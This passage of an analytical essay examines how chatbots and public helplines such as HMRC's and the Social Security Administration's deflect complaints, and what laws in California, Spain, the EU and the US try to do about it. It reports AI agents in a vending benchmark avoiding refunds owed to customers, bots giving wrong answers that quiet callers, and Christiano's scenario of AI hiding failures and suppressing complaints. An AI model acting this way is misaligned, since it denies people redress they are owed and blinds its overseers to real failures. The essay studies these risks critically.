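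The fines look large enough to matter, at up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. If each refusal to connect a customer to a person counts as a violation and saves the firm $13.50, refusing loses money once more than about one refusal in 740 leads to a $10,000 fine. But the committee's analysis notes that only public prosecutors can enforce the rule, and they will mostly learn about violations from customers who complain. One commenter on Slashdot predicted that firms would book a call for the next day and then claim that the customer hadn't picked up. The attorney general could try to prevent this by writing regulations on compliance, which the law allows, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026).

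AB 1609 sets a target for access to an employee, which is a proxy for solving problems. A firm could meet it with an employee who answers in two minutes but has no power to give refunds, like the first-level agents at the Indian call centre that Dukes and Zhu studied. The target is still useful because it makes firms restore the hidden button for reaching a person, and a customer who gets through can at least get a refusal to take elsewhere.

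PYMNTS reports that the software makers Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the handoff to a human into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. This keeps clients from paying twice for the same problem, but it also means Zendesk loses its fee whenever a customer reaches a person.

### Spain's deadlines and audits

Spain's law covers much more of the process. Clifford Chance's *Legal bites on consumer protection in Spain (I)* (2026) explains that it applies to basic services such as energy, transport, telecoms and banking, and to other consumer businesses that are large by staff, turnover or assets. These firms can't rely on an answering machine alone. A caller who asks for a person must get one within three minutes on average in at least 95% of cases, and people over 65 or with a disability have priority. Firms must resolve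 complaints within 15 business days, deal with wrong charges within five days, and handle interruptions to essential services within two hours.

The three-minute rule is another access target, and firms could meet it by answering quickly but still take a long time to help. The law limits the most obvious ways of doing this, because a call counts as attended only if the caller can explain the problem and get personal assistance. A dissatisfied caller also has a right to speak to a supervisor, so firms have much less to gain from a first tier that has no power to solve problems.

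The 15-day deadline comes closer to requiring a result, though a reasoned refusal presumably counts as "resolved". Even a refusal helps a customer with a good claim, because Spanish consumers generally have to try to settle a dispute before they can sue. Clifford Chance notes that a claim to customer service meets this requirement if the firm replies unsatisfactorily or doesn't reply at all. The law also helps the customer prove she submitted the claim by letting her ask for a lasting record, such as an email.

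Large firms must also assess the quality of their service every year, have an accredited auditor check the measurements, and publish both the assessment and the audit. The first assessments to cover a full year, 2027, should reach the authorities by the end of March 2028. These audits could be very useful or nearly useless, depending on what firms choose to measure. An auditor can confirm that 96% of callers got a person in three minutes and that satisfaction averaged 4.2 out of five without finding out whether anyone got a refund. Having the auditor phone a random sample of people who gave up partway through a contact would be a modest extra step.

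### The EU's two sets of rules

A new EU right to speak to a human seems narrower than Irish media made it sound in July 2026. Wilson (2026), in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, wrote that shoppers would soon be able to ask for a person. The Connaught Telegraph, in *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (2026), reported it as a right for people shopping by phone. But Ireland's Department of Finance is implementing the rules, and they appear to come from a 2023 EU directive on financial services sold at a distance. That directive guarantees customers access to a person before they sign a contract, when the firm is keenest to talk to them anyway, but only "in justified cases" afterwards.

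Other traders have had a vaguer duty for years. The EU requires that consumers be able to contact a trader "quickly" and communicate "efficiently", according to *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, a guide from the software vendor Unless. But before the new proposal, no right to human contact applied across all sectors, as Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* explained.

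The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) may fill that gap. In a press release from her party, the SPÖ (2026), the Austrian MEP Elisabeth Grossmann welcomed a planned right to a human contact. She described passengers who seek compensation for a cancelled flight, get stuck in an endless chatbot loop and abandon their claims. *EU-Kommission stellt Digitalgesetz vor* (Bergt, 2026), a report in the German newspaper *taz*, also has "more human service" in its headline. The right would be another rule about access, and its value would depend on what the human contact had the power to do.

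Another part of the proposal might matter more. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a general ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or distort their economic behaviour. Hiding the route to a refund could break this ban, even if the firm answers every call on time. A broad standard is harder to game than a three-minute target, but firms can't be sure in advance what it forbids, and courts will need years to work it out. The Commission could fine firms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and the law would apply 12 months after entering into force, so it is unlikely to bind anyone before 2028.

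### A cap on foreign call centres

In March 2026 the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026), proposed limiting the share of customer calls that phone, cable and satellite companies handle at foreign call centres, and asked whether 30% would be a suitable cap. Staff abroad would have to be proficient in American English and tell callers that the call was being handled outside the United States. Callers could ask to be transferred to a US call centre. The FCC cites many complaints from consumers who blamed their unsolved problems on poor communication with foreign staff.

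A call centre's location is a poor measure of service quality, and a bot could help a company meet the cap. Suppose a cable company takes 1,000 calls, half of them abroad, and gives 300 of the foreign calls to a bot. Staff abroad now handle 200 of the 700 calls that people answer, or 29%, so the company complies without hiring any Americans. If the FCC also counted the bot's calls in the total, the share would be 20%. The right to a transfer from a foreign call centre would also do little for a caller who can't get past the bot.

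In the column *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, consumer advocate Elliott (2026) complains that Washington is leaving some consumers trapped in AI chat loops while states pass laws against such loops. The FCC did ask whether to extend its proposals to emails, texts and online chats. But those proposals concern where staff work, and extending them would only apply the same rules to more channels unless the final version also covers service without staff.

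### Paying without a claim

Sometimes a rule can directly set what the customer receives. According to Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, customers before 2019 got compensation in only about one in seven cases of slow repairs, late installations and missed appointments. Most of the big broadband and landline companies then joined a scheme to pay it automatically. The initial rates were £8 a day for a fault that wasn't fixed after two working days and £25 for an engineer who didn't turn up. Because customers don't have to ask for the money, a bot can't deflect their claims.

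This works because the company's own systems record that the line was down or the engineer was late. An airline also knows which flights it cancelled, so it could pay the passengers in Grossmann's example without making them argue with a chatbot. But a shop doesn't know that a kettle arrived cracked until the customer tells it. Somebody still has to listen to claims like this, and the rules so far deal much more with how quickly that person must answer than with what they must be able to do.

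## Does the comparison with government hold?

A customer with a cracked kettle can buy her next one from another shop, but a taxpayer with the wrong tax code can't switch to another tax office. If a public body quieted complaints the way some firms do, the people affected would have fewer ways to escape it and might lose far more than $40. The worry can be put as an argument with five premises:

1. Someone scores a system on how much discontent people express.
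2. Expressed discontent can fall without redress.
3. For some grievances, quieting people costs less than redress.
4. An optimiser takes the cheaper way.
5. The people affected cannot restore the lost signal.

Such a system will therefore quiet some grievances that it should redress.

The system could be a chatbot, a helpline or a ministry that leaves most of its decisions to AI. The first four premises are enough to explain why it would start quieting justified grievances, as long as some of those grievances are easy to quiet. The fifth explains why it would continue, since an organization that stops hearing complaints loses much of its evidence that anything is wrong. Nobody seems to have published this argument with customer service as the evidence.

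### How far customer service supports it

Complaints clearly can fall without redress, as they do when customers leave silently or believe a bot's false answer.

For claims, it is nearly a matter of arithmetic that quieting can be cheaper. Let *Q* be the cost of quieting a grievance and *R* the cost of redress. Let *x* be the chance that a quieted grievance comes back to trouble the system, and *F* the cost when it does. Quieting is cheaper if

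$$Q + xF < R$$

For the kettle, *Q* is $1.84 and *R* is $41.84, so the shop saves money by quieting the customer unless *xF* reaches $40. If one customer in 100 comes back with a lawyer or a journalist, each of them would have to cost the shop $4,000 to cancel the saving. This doesn't apply to service requests, because they cost too little to solve.

The premise that a system is scored on complaints fits customer service only loosely. Firms mostly count contacts, including many questions that express no discontent, and Andon Labs scored its vending machines on money. A government scored directly on complaints would have a stronger incentive to quiet them than most firms do.

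The claim that an optimiser takes the cheaper way is too strong. Several models in Vending-Bench avoided paying refunds, but GPT-5.5 had the same instructions and paid them all. "Often takes the cheaper way" is easier to defend. This weaker premise makes the conclusion probable rather than certain, which is still worrying when a system handles millions of cases.

The customer service cases mostly count against the fifth premise. A union revealed the mistake at Commonwealth Bank, Moffatt kept a screenshot, and researchers found the customers who had left the telecoms firm without complaining, which the firm had missed. But the people who exposed these problems were often outsiders with access to records, and very rarely customers who had given up. The comparison with government therefore depends heavily on whether such outsiders exist there and what they can find out.

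### Getting what one can measure

The best-known version of the wider worry comes from *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019). The first half describes a slower catastrophe than the usual picture of a powerful, malicious AI system suddenly taking over, which Christiano thinks is probably wrong.

Christiano starts by contrasting goals that are easy to measure with the goals people really have. Checking whether an argument persuaded someone is much easier than checking whether it helped her work out what is true. Reported crimes are easier to count than crimes prevented. People can pursue an easily measured goal by trying many things and keeping whatever raises the number. Machine learning does this on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to get much better at pursuing the measurable goals than the real ones.

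One of the essay's examples is very close to complaint deflection. Police forces use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. Presumably some of this comes from better policing at first, but eventually it comes from hiding failures, suppressing complaints and giving citizens a false sense of security. People notice such problems for a while and respond with better measures and new restrictions. As the systems grow more complicated, fixing them becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, and people hand that job to trial and error as well. Christiano doesn't discuss customer service. (The second half of the essay is about AI systems that come to seek influence for its own sake, and helplines offer no evidence on that.)

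Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted in the comments on Christiano's essay that this halfway state would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI, which mostly does what they want, would use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo things like manipulation by social media. If they had lost the power to undo such things, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he agreed that the bad period might look short to an onlooker.

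Shulman also quoted an earlier text by Christiano about a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make its sensors show good things happening. It can do this by improving the world or by controlling what reaches the sensors, which is usually easier. Christiano replied that plots to corrupt a sensor would mostly leave hints along the way that a weaker AI could recognise. A complaints line is also a sensor, but a company can corrupt it without a plot, by adding a few reasonable-looking questions before it transfers the caller.

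Governments have long managed by crude measures, and people have usually noticed when the numbers became absurd. That history is an obvious reply to Christiano, but it comes from institutions full of human staff, who talk to the public and to each other. Public helplines are a useful test because they already combine targets, automation and callers who can't go elsewhere.

### Waiting for the tax office

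The people who run a tax helpline save staff time when nobody calls, but they save nothing by denying a repayment, because the money comes out of tax revenue, not their budget. Unlike the kettle shop, HMRC, Britain's tax authority, therefore has an incentive to avoid every call, including service requests.

The National Audit Office reports that HMRC's customers and their agents spent 7.0 million hours (798 years) waiting to speak to an adviser in 2022-23, up from 365 years in 2019-20. Advisers spent 4.7 million hours answering and handling calls, so callers waited about an hour and a half for every hour advisers spent on calls. At the $20 an hour that Sunstein uses for paperwork, the waiting was worth about $140 million, none of which appears in HMRC's accounts.

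Advisers' time on calls had fallen by 6% over those three years, while the average call had become 21% longer, which implies that advisers answered about 22% fewer calls. The National Audit Office also found that the new digital services had relieved the pressure less than HMRC expected, which is a reason to doubt that the missing callers had found what they needed online. Williams (2024), in *HMRC gets £51m to improve helplines*, reports the auditors' view that HMRC had reduced helpline staff too early in its move online.

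HMRC also did badly the next year, 2023-24, when it answered 66.4% of calls against a target of 85%, according to *HMRC accused of damaging trust in the tax system* (2025), an article by ICAEW, an accountants' professional body. *HMRC castigated by MPs for cutting customers off calls* (Goundar, 2025) reports that HMRC also cut off about 44,000 callers who had been on hold for 70 minutes. Around seven million people can't use the online services, so some of those who couldn't get through had no alternative.

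In January 2025 the MPs on the Public Accounts Committee went further and questioned HMRC's motives. In *HMRC Customer Service and Accounts*, they expressed concern that HMRC had "sought to degrade its telephone service to drive taxpayers to digital channels". Jim Harra, who ran HMRC, called the committee's claims "completely baseless", according to Civil Service World, and said waits had fallen by 17 minutes since April 2024.

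Harra may well be right about the motive. HMRC openly wanted people to go online, and it chose to play the recorded message and then end some calls, but that doesn't mean anyone wanted people to spend an hour on hold. A bad forecast explains the waits about as well. HMRC expected calls to fall and cut staff, but the calls came anyway. Waits fell after the Treasury provided more money, which fits that explanation a little better than the committee's.

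The five-premise argument doesn't depend on who is right. A helpline that loses callers because of a bad forecast still reports fewer answered calls and lower costs, and someone has to check separately whether those callers solved their problems.

Quieting callers also costs HMRC money in a way it wouldn't cost a shop. Many people ring because they want to pay the right tax, and some who give up will pay too little. This loss ought to make HMRC more interested in answering, but it is hard to trace to an unanswered call.

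By late 2026 HMRC was under strong pressure to save money. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026) reports a target of £886 million in gross efficiencies by 2028-29, about 15% of HMRC's planned spending and a larger percentage than any other department's. But HMRC spent £0.8 billion more in 2025-26 than the year before, and recruited more than 1,600 compliance staff to help collect unpaid tax. The overview's key takeaways don't mention phone waits. HMRC still publishes service figures, and *8 September HMRC update gives July 2026 service read* (2026), a blog post from the business-information company RecoupIQ, notes the release of the July update.

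### Social Security's phone bot

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement and disability benefits. In April 2025 it put an AI bot on its national phone line, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The bot answers 74 common questions. Callers told KFF Health News that they got canned responses unrelated to their questions. In AARP's informal test, the bot referred the caller to the website and said she could hang up.

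The fullest account is *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General covering the year to September 2025. The SSA's phone line received about 94 million calls. Automation handled 37% of them and employees 35%. Callers abandoned 25%, and the remaining 3% got a busy message.

SSA counts calls handled by automation as "served". The auditors describe these callers as people who used self-service and did not go through to an employee, so the figure works much like a containment rate. A caller who asks about a missing payment, hears an answer about replacement cards and hangs up would apparently count as served. SSA offers a survey after calls with an employee, and 87% of those who answered the question said their issue was resolved on the first contact. It offers no such survey to callers who dealt only with the bot, and instead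 collects their feedback through a general form on its website.

SSA's most impressive claim is that it served 65% more callers in 2025 than the year before. It served 67.8 million, which implies about 41 million the previous year. Automation was then handling around 300,000 calls a month, or 3.6 million a year, which leaves about 37.5 million for employees. In 2025 employees handled about 33 million. If these figures are comparable, employees served roughly 12% fewer callers, and automation accounts for the whole increase.

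The two years' figures may not be quite comparable, since SSA changed its phone system between them and the auditors didn't check the older data. For part of 2025, SSA also counted the automated system's responses instead of calls, which would overstate how many calls it handled. Many of the automated answers were surely useful, since they let someone check the status of a claim at midnight. But the growth is in automated answers, the category where SSA knows least about whether it helped.

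*The Real Cost of Downsizing Social Security* (2026), a New Yorker article by E. Tammy Kim, quotes Jen Burdick, a legal-services lawyer in Philadelphia, on how she ends up abandoning calls. She told Kim that the AI keeps asking whether she wants to hang up. "Eventually, I get mad and say yes." Burdick will presumably call back because this is her job, but some of her clients wouldn't.

### How long callers waited

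SSA's main published measure is the "average speed of answer", which was 15 minutes in the year the auditors examined. When the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the system offers to call people back. The average counts anyone who accepts immediately as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes.

| Minutes, year to September 2025 | January | September | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
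| Published average speed of answer | 30 | 7 | 15 |
| Time on hold, for callers who declined a callback | 100 | 19 | 59 |
| Wait for a callback | 152 | 62 | 109 |

The annual hold time in the table comes from Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) and the other figures from the audit. The published average is easy to reproduce. About 9.3 million callers stayed on hold and 23.8 million got a callback, so counting callbacks as zero gives

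$$\frac{9.3 \times 59 + 23.8 \times 0}{33.1} \approx 17 \text{ minutes}$$

which is close to SSA's 15. Counting the actual wait for a callback gives

$$\frac{9.3 \times 59 + 23.8 \times 109}{33.1} \approx 95 \text{ minutes}$$

A callback is much better than an hour of recorded music because people can get on with their day, but they are still waiting. As Kathleen Romig of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, said in Axios' *Social Security Administration announces reduced phone, in-person wait times* (2025), "You're just waiting in a different way." The 95-minute figure therefore overstates the nuisance, but people waited much longer to talk to someone than the 15-minute figure suggests.

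Neither average includes the about 25 million calls that ended without service. Some callers hung up, some missed the callback, and some never got one because SSA cancels any callbacks left at the end of the day. SSA counts the cancelled callbacks as abandoned calls, even though those callers were still waiting. Leaving automation aside, roughly 42% of calls from people trying to reach an employee failed.

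In March 2025 SSA's website also showed 13 other measures, including hold times and callback waits. By July it had removed nearly everything except the average speed of answer, the number of callers served, the calls handled by automation and the share answered within given times. Nextgov reports that Frank Bisignano, the commissioner, told lawmakers SSA had changed the measures to avoid discouraging people from calling. That concern is reasonable, since someone who sees a two-hour wait might put off an urgent call. But she might also choose a quieter time or clear her afternoon, and the shorter figure doesn't help her do either.

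The auditors found that SSA's published figures were accurate and that service had improved during the year. SSA's press release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), has the improvement in its title. That is fair, since every row of the table was far better in September than in January, and counting callbacks as zero can't explain the improvement. But an accurate figure can still give a misleading idea of the wait.

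Part of the improvement came from moving staff. In July 2025 SSA began assigning about 1,000 field office employees to the national line each day, and they did no field office work on those days. The average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5. SSA told the auditors that it had seen no major problems in the offices, but the auditors didn't check. A field office manager, given the pseudonym Jean in Kim's article, said of the office's work, "It's all falling behind." SSA may have used its staff better, or it may have taken them from work that the public figures didn't cover.

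The latest results look better still. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), a news report on SSA's announcement, gives an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes for the year to September 2026. It also reports no busy signals in the last six months and says automation handled 40% of calls. SSA reported that field office waits were more than 30% shorter than two years earlier, which is some evidence against the worry about moving staff. But if SSA still counts callbacks as zero minutes, the actual average wait on the phone line could be much longer than 5.6 minutes. Jean noticed that the waits on an internal scorecard often exceeded an hour.

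### What an audit can recover

The Washington Post's *Social Security stops reporting call wait times and other metrics* (2025) made the removal of these figures public that June. The figures did come back, which counts against the premise that people can't restore a lost signal.

Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff then made more than 50 test calls. Her office reported that over half never reached a person and that the rest waited 102 minutes on average. The sample was rough, and auditors later put the average time on hold that month at 64.5 minutes, but the survey was enough to show that the official figure of 13.3 minutes was incomplete. Warren asked for an audit, Bisignano agreed, and the inspector general published it five months later.

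The auditors could recover hold times and callback waits because SSA still collected them. They couldn't tell how many of the 35 million callers served by automation had solved their problem, or whether callbacks came within the estimated time, since SSA didn't record the estimate. An outsider with legal powers can make an agency reveal a number it has stopped publishing, but not one it never collected. The fifth premise is therefore wrong about unpublished measures but close to right about those never collected, at least until someone pays for a new survey.

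### No other tax office

Citizens mostly can't leave the way customers can. This is the easiest objection to the comparison, but it makes the problem worse for a government. When an unhappy customer leaves, the company loses her future spending, which makes quieting her more expensive. But a taxpayer who gives up on the phone still owes tax, and a pensioner who gives up still depends on the Social Security Administration for her pension.

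One advantage of people being unable to leave is that those who would complain loudest have to stay. Hirschman's railways lost such customers, but accountants must keep dealing with HMRC. They wait in the same queues as everyone else, and their professional bodies have the staff to act on the problem. The Chartered Institute of Taxation's *PAC report criticises HMRC's customer service deterioration* (2025) describes a joint study with ICAEW, which found that more than a third of contact attempts were to chase existing enquiries. The institute also gave evidence to the MPs.

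People without a professional body have fewer options. Some Americans get help from a member of Congress, and AARP describes a case that SSA resolved only after Senator Lisa Murkowski's office stepped in. Congressional offices hear about problems that dashboards don't record, but only from people who think to contact them.

### Elections, courts and newspapers

Democratic governments also face pressures that a shop doesn't, and in Britain these worked quickly. HMRC planned to close its self-assessment helpline for half of each year but dropped the plan after a public outcry, as the BBC's *People face 23-minute wait for HMRC helplines* reports. Two months later, within hours of a critical report from the National Audit Office, the Treasury announced £51 million for the helplines.

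The American record is more mixed. Wagner (2026) reports in *Bisignano deflects customer service questions in congressional testimony* that Bisignano frequently tried to shout over Democratic lawmakers at a hearing in June 2026. Voters can punish a government for that, but they get only one vote every few years to cover every issue. Courts can deal with individual cases, but they can't help someone who gave up on hold before getting a decision.

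These pressures work best on problems that people know they have. Everyone who waits an hour knows it and can tell a reporter. Someone who believes a bot's wrong answer about her pension sees nothing to report, and neither does someone who feels so well treated that she stops asking. Elections, courts and newspapers therefore protect people fairly well against hassle but poorly against pacification. All the corrections at HMRC, for example, concerned access to the phone line. A government whose AI gave wrong answers promptly and kindly would be harder to catch.

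### Governments that mean well

A firm wants profit, which gives it a reason to refuse valid claims. A government may want its citizens to do well, and if it does, it doesn't have that reason, because a benefits agency such as SSA exists to pay people what they are entitled to.

Even well-meaning leaders have to pass their intentions on to the people and programs doing the work, usually as a target. HMRC's strategy was partly benevolent, since handling simple queries online was supposed to free staff for people who needed extra support. But the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *LITRG* (2024), a reaction to the auditors' findings, called HMRC "too aggressive" in forcing people off the phone, while agreeing that digital services can be quicker and easier for those who can use them. A well-meaning minister may also be easier to fool than a greedy one. The owner of the kettle shop knows that unpaid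 refunds save money, but a well-meaning minister who sees complaints falling may sincerely conclude that people are happier.

The objection succeeds if the government measures welfare by something other than discontent. For example, an agency scored on whether eligible people received the right amount would gain nothing from their silence. The argument would not apply to that agency, because it describes only systems scored on discontent.

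### If AI makes solutions cheap

A capable AI might solve people's problems rather than put them off, because solving them would cost less. This is probably right for service requests, and it is already happening. There is no reason to stall a caller when an agent can correct an address or explain a letter in seconds, and a caller who gets what she needs doesn't ring again.

For claims, though, cheaper automation doesn't reduce the shop's financial incentive to quiet the customer. If the cost of an automated contact falls from $1.84 to ten cents, paying for the kettle costs the shop $40.10 and quieting the customer costs ten cents. The difference is still $40, because AI doesn't make the refund smaller. AI may also make quieting more effective, since a model that is good at explaining things is probably good at persuading people too.

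AI can still help with claims in less direct ways. It can check evidence cheaply, so an organisation that refused valid claims for fear of fraud could afford to pay them. It can also prevent the wrong, as when the shop fixes its packaging. And if an agency's score doesn't treat payments to entitled people as a cost, the $40 isn't counted. A claim is then much like a service request, and solving it may well be the cheapest option. So the optimistic case is stronger for a benefits agency than for a shop, as long as the agency has no target for reducing what it pays out.

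Very large claims are hard to quiet. In the refund example, the extra hassle did not stop anyone who was owed $100. The number of people waiting for a hearing after SSA refused them disability benefits rose by more than 73,000 between January 2025 and February 2026, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026). Slower hearings could account for much of the rise, but these people's grievances remain visible. The argument applies best to grievances that are too small to fight over individually, and a government can face millions of them.

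### When quiet is good news

Sometimes people stop complaining because things have got better. Most contacts with a helpline are probably routine, and most callers who go quiet after an answer probably got what they needed. Treating every fall in complaints as suspicious would punish the agencies that improve.

The difficulty is that the number of complaints depends on two things. If *W* is the number of people wronged and *s* the share of them who speak up, then

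$$\text{complaints} = W \times s$$

Suppose 2,000 people have a wrong tax code and half of them complain, making 1,000 complaints. If complaints fall to 600, the tax office could have corrected 800 codes, with half of the remaining 1,200 people still complaining. Or every code could still be wrong, with only 30% of people now complaining. Any score based on the number of complaints would be the same in both cases.

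To tell them apart, someone has to measure *W* without waiting for people to complain. A tax office is better placed to do this than a shop because it already holds people's pay records and tax codes. It could check a random sample of a few thousand every year and count the errors, including those affecting people who have never phoned.
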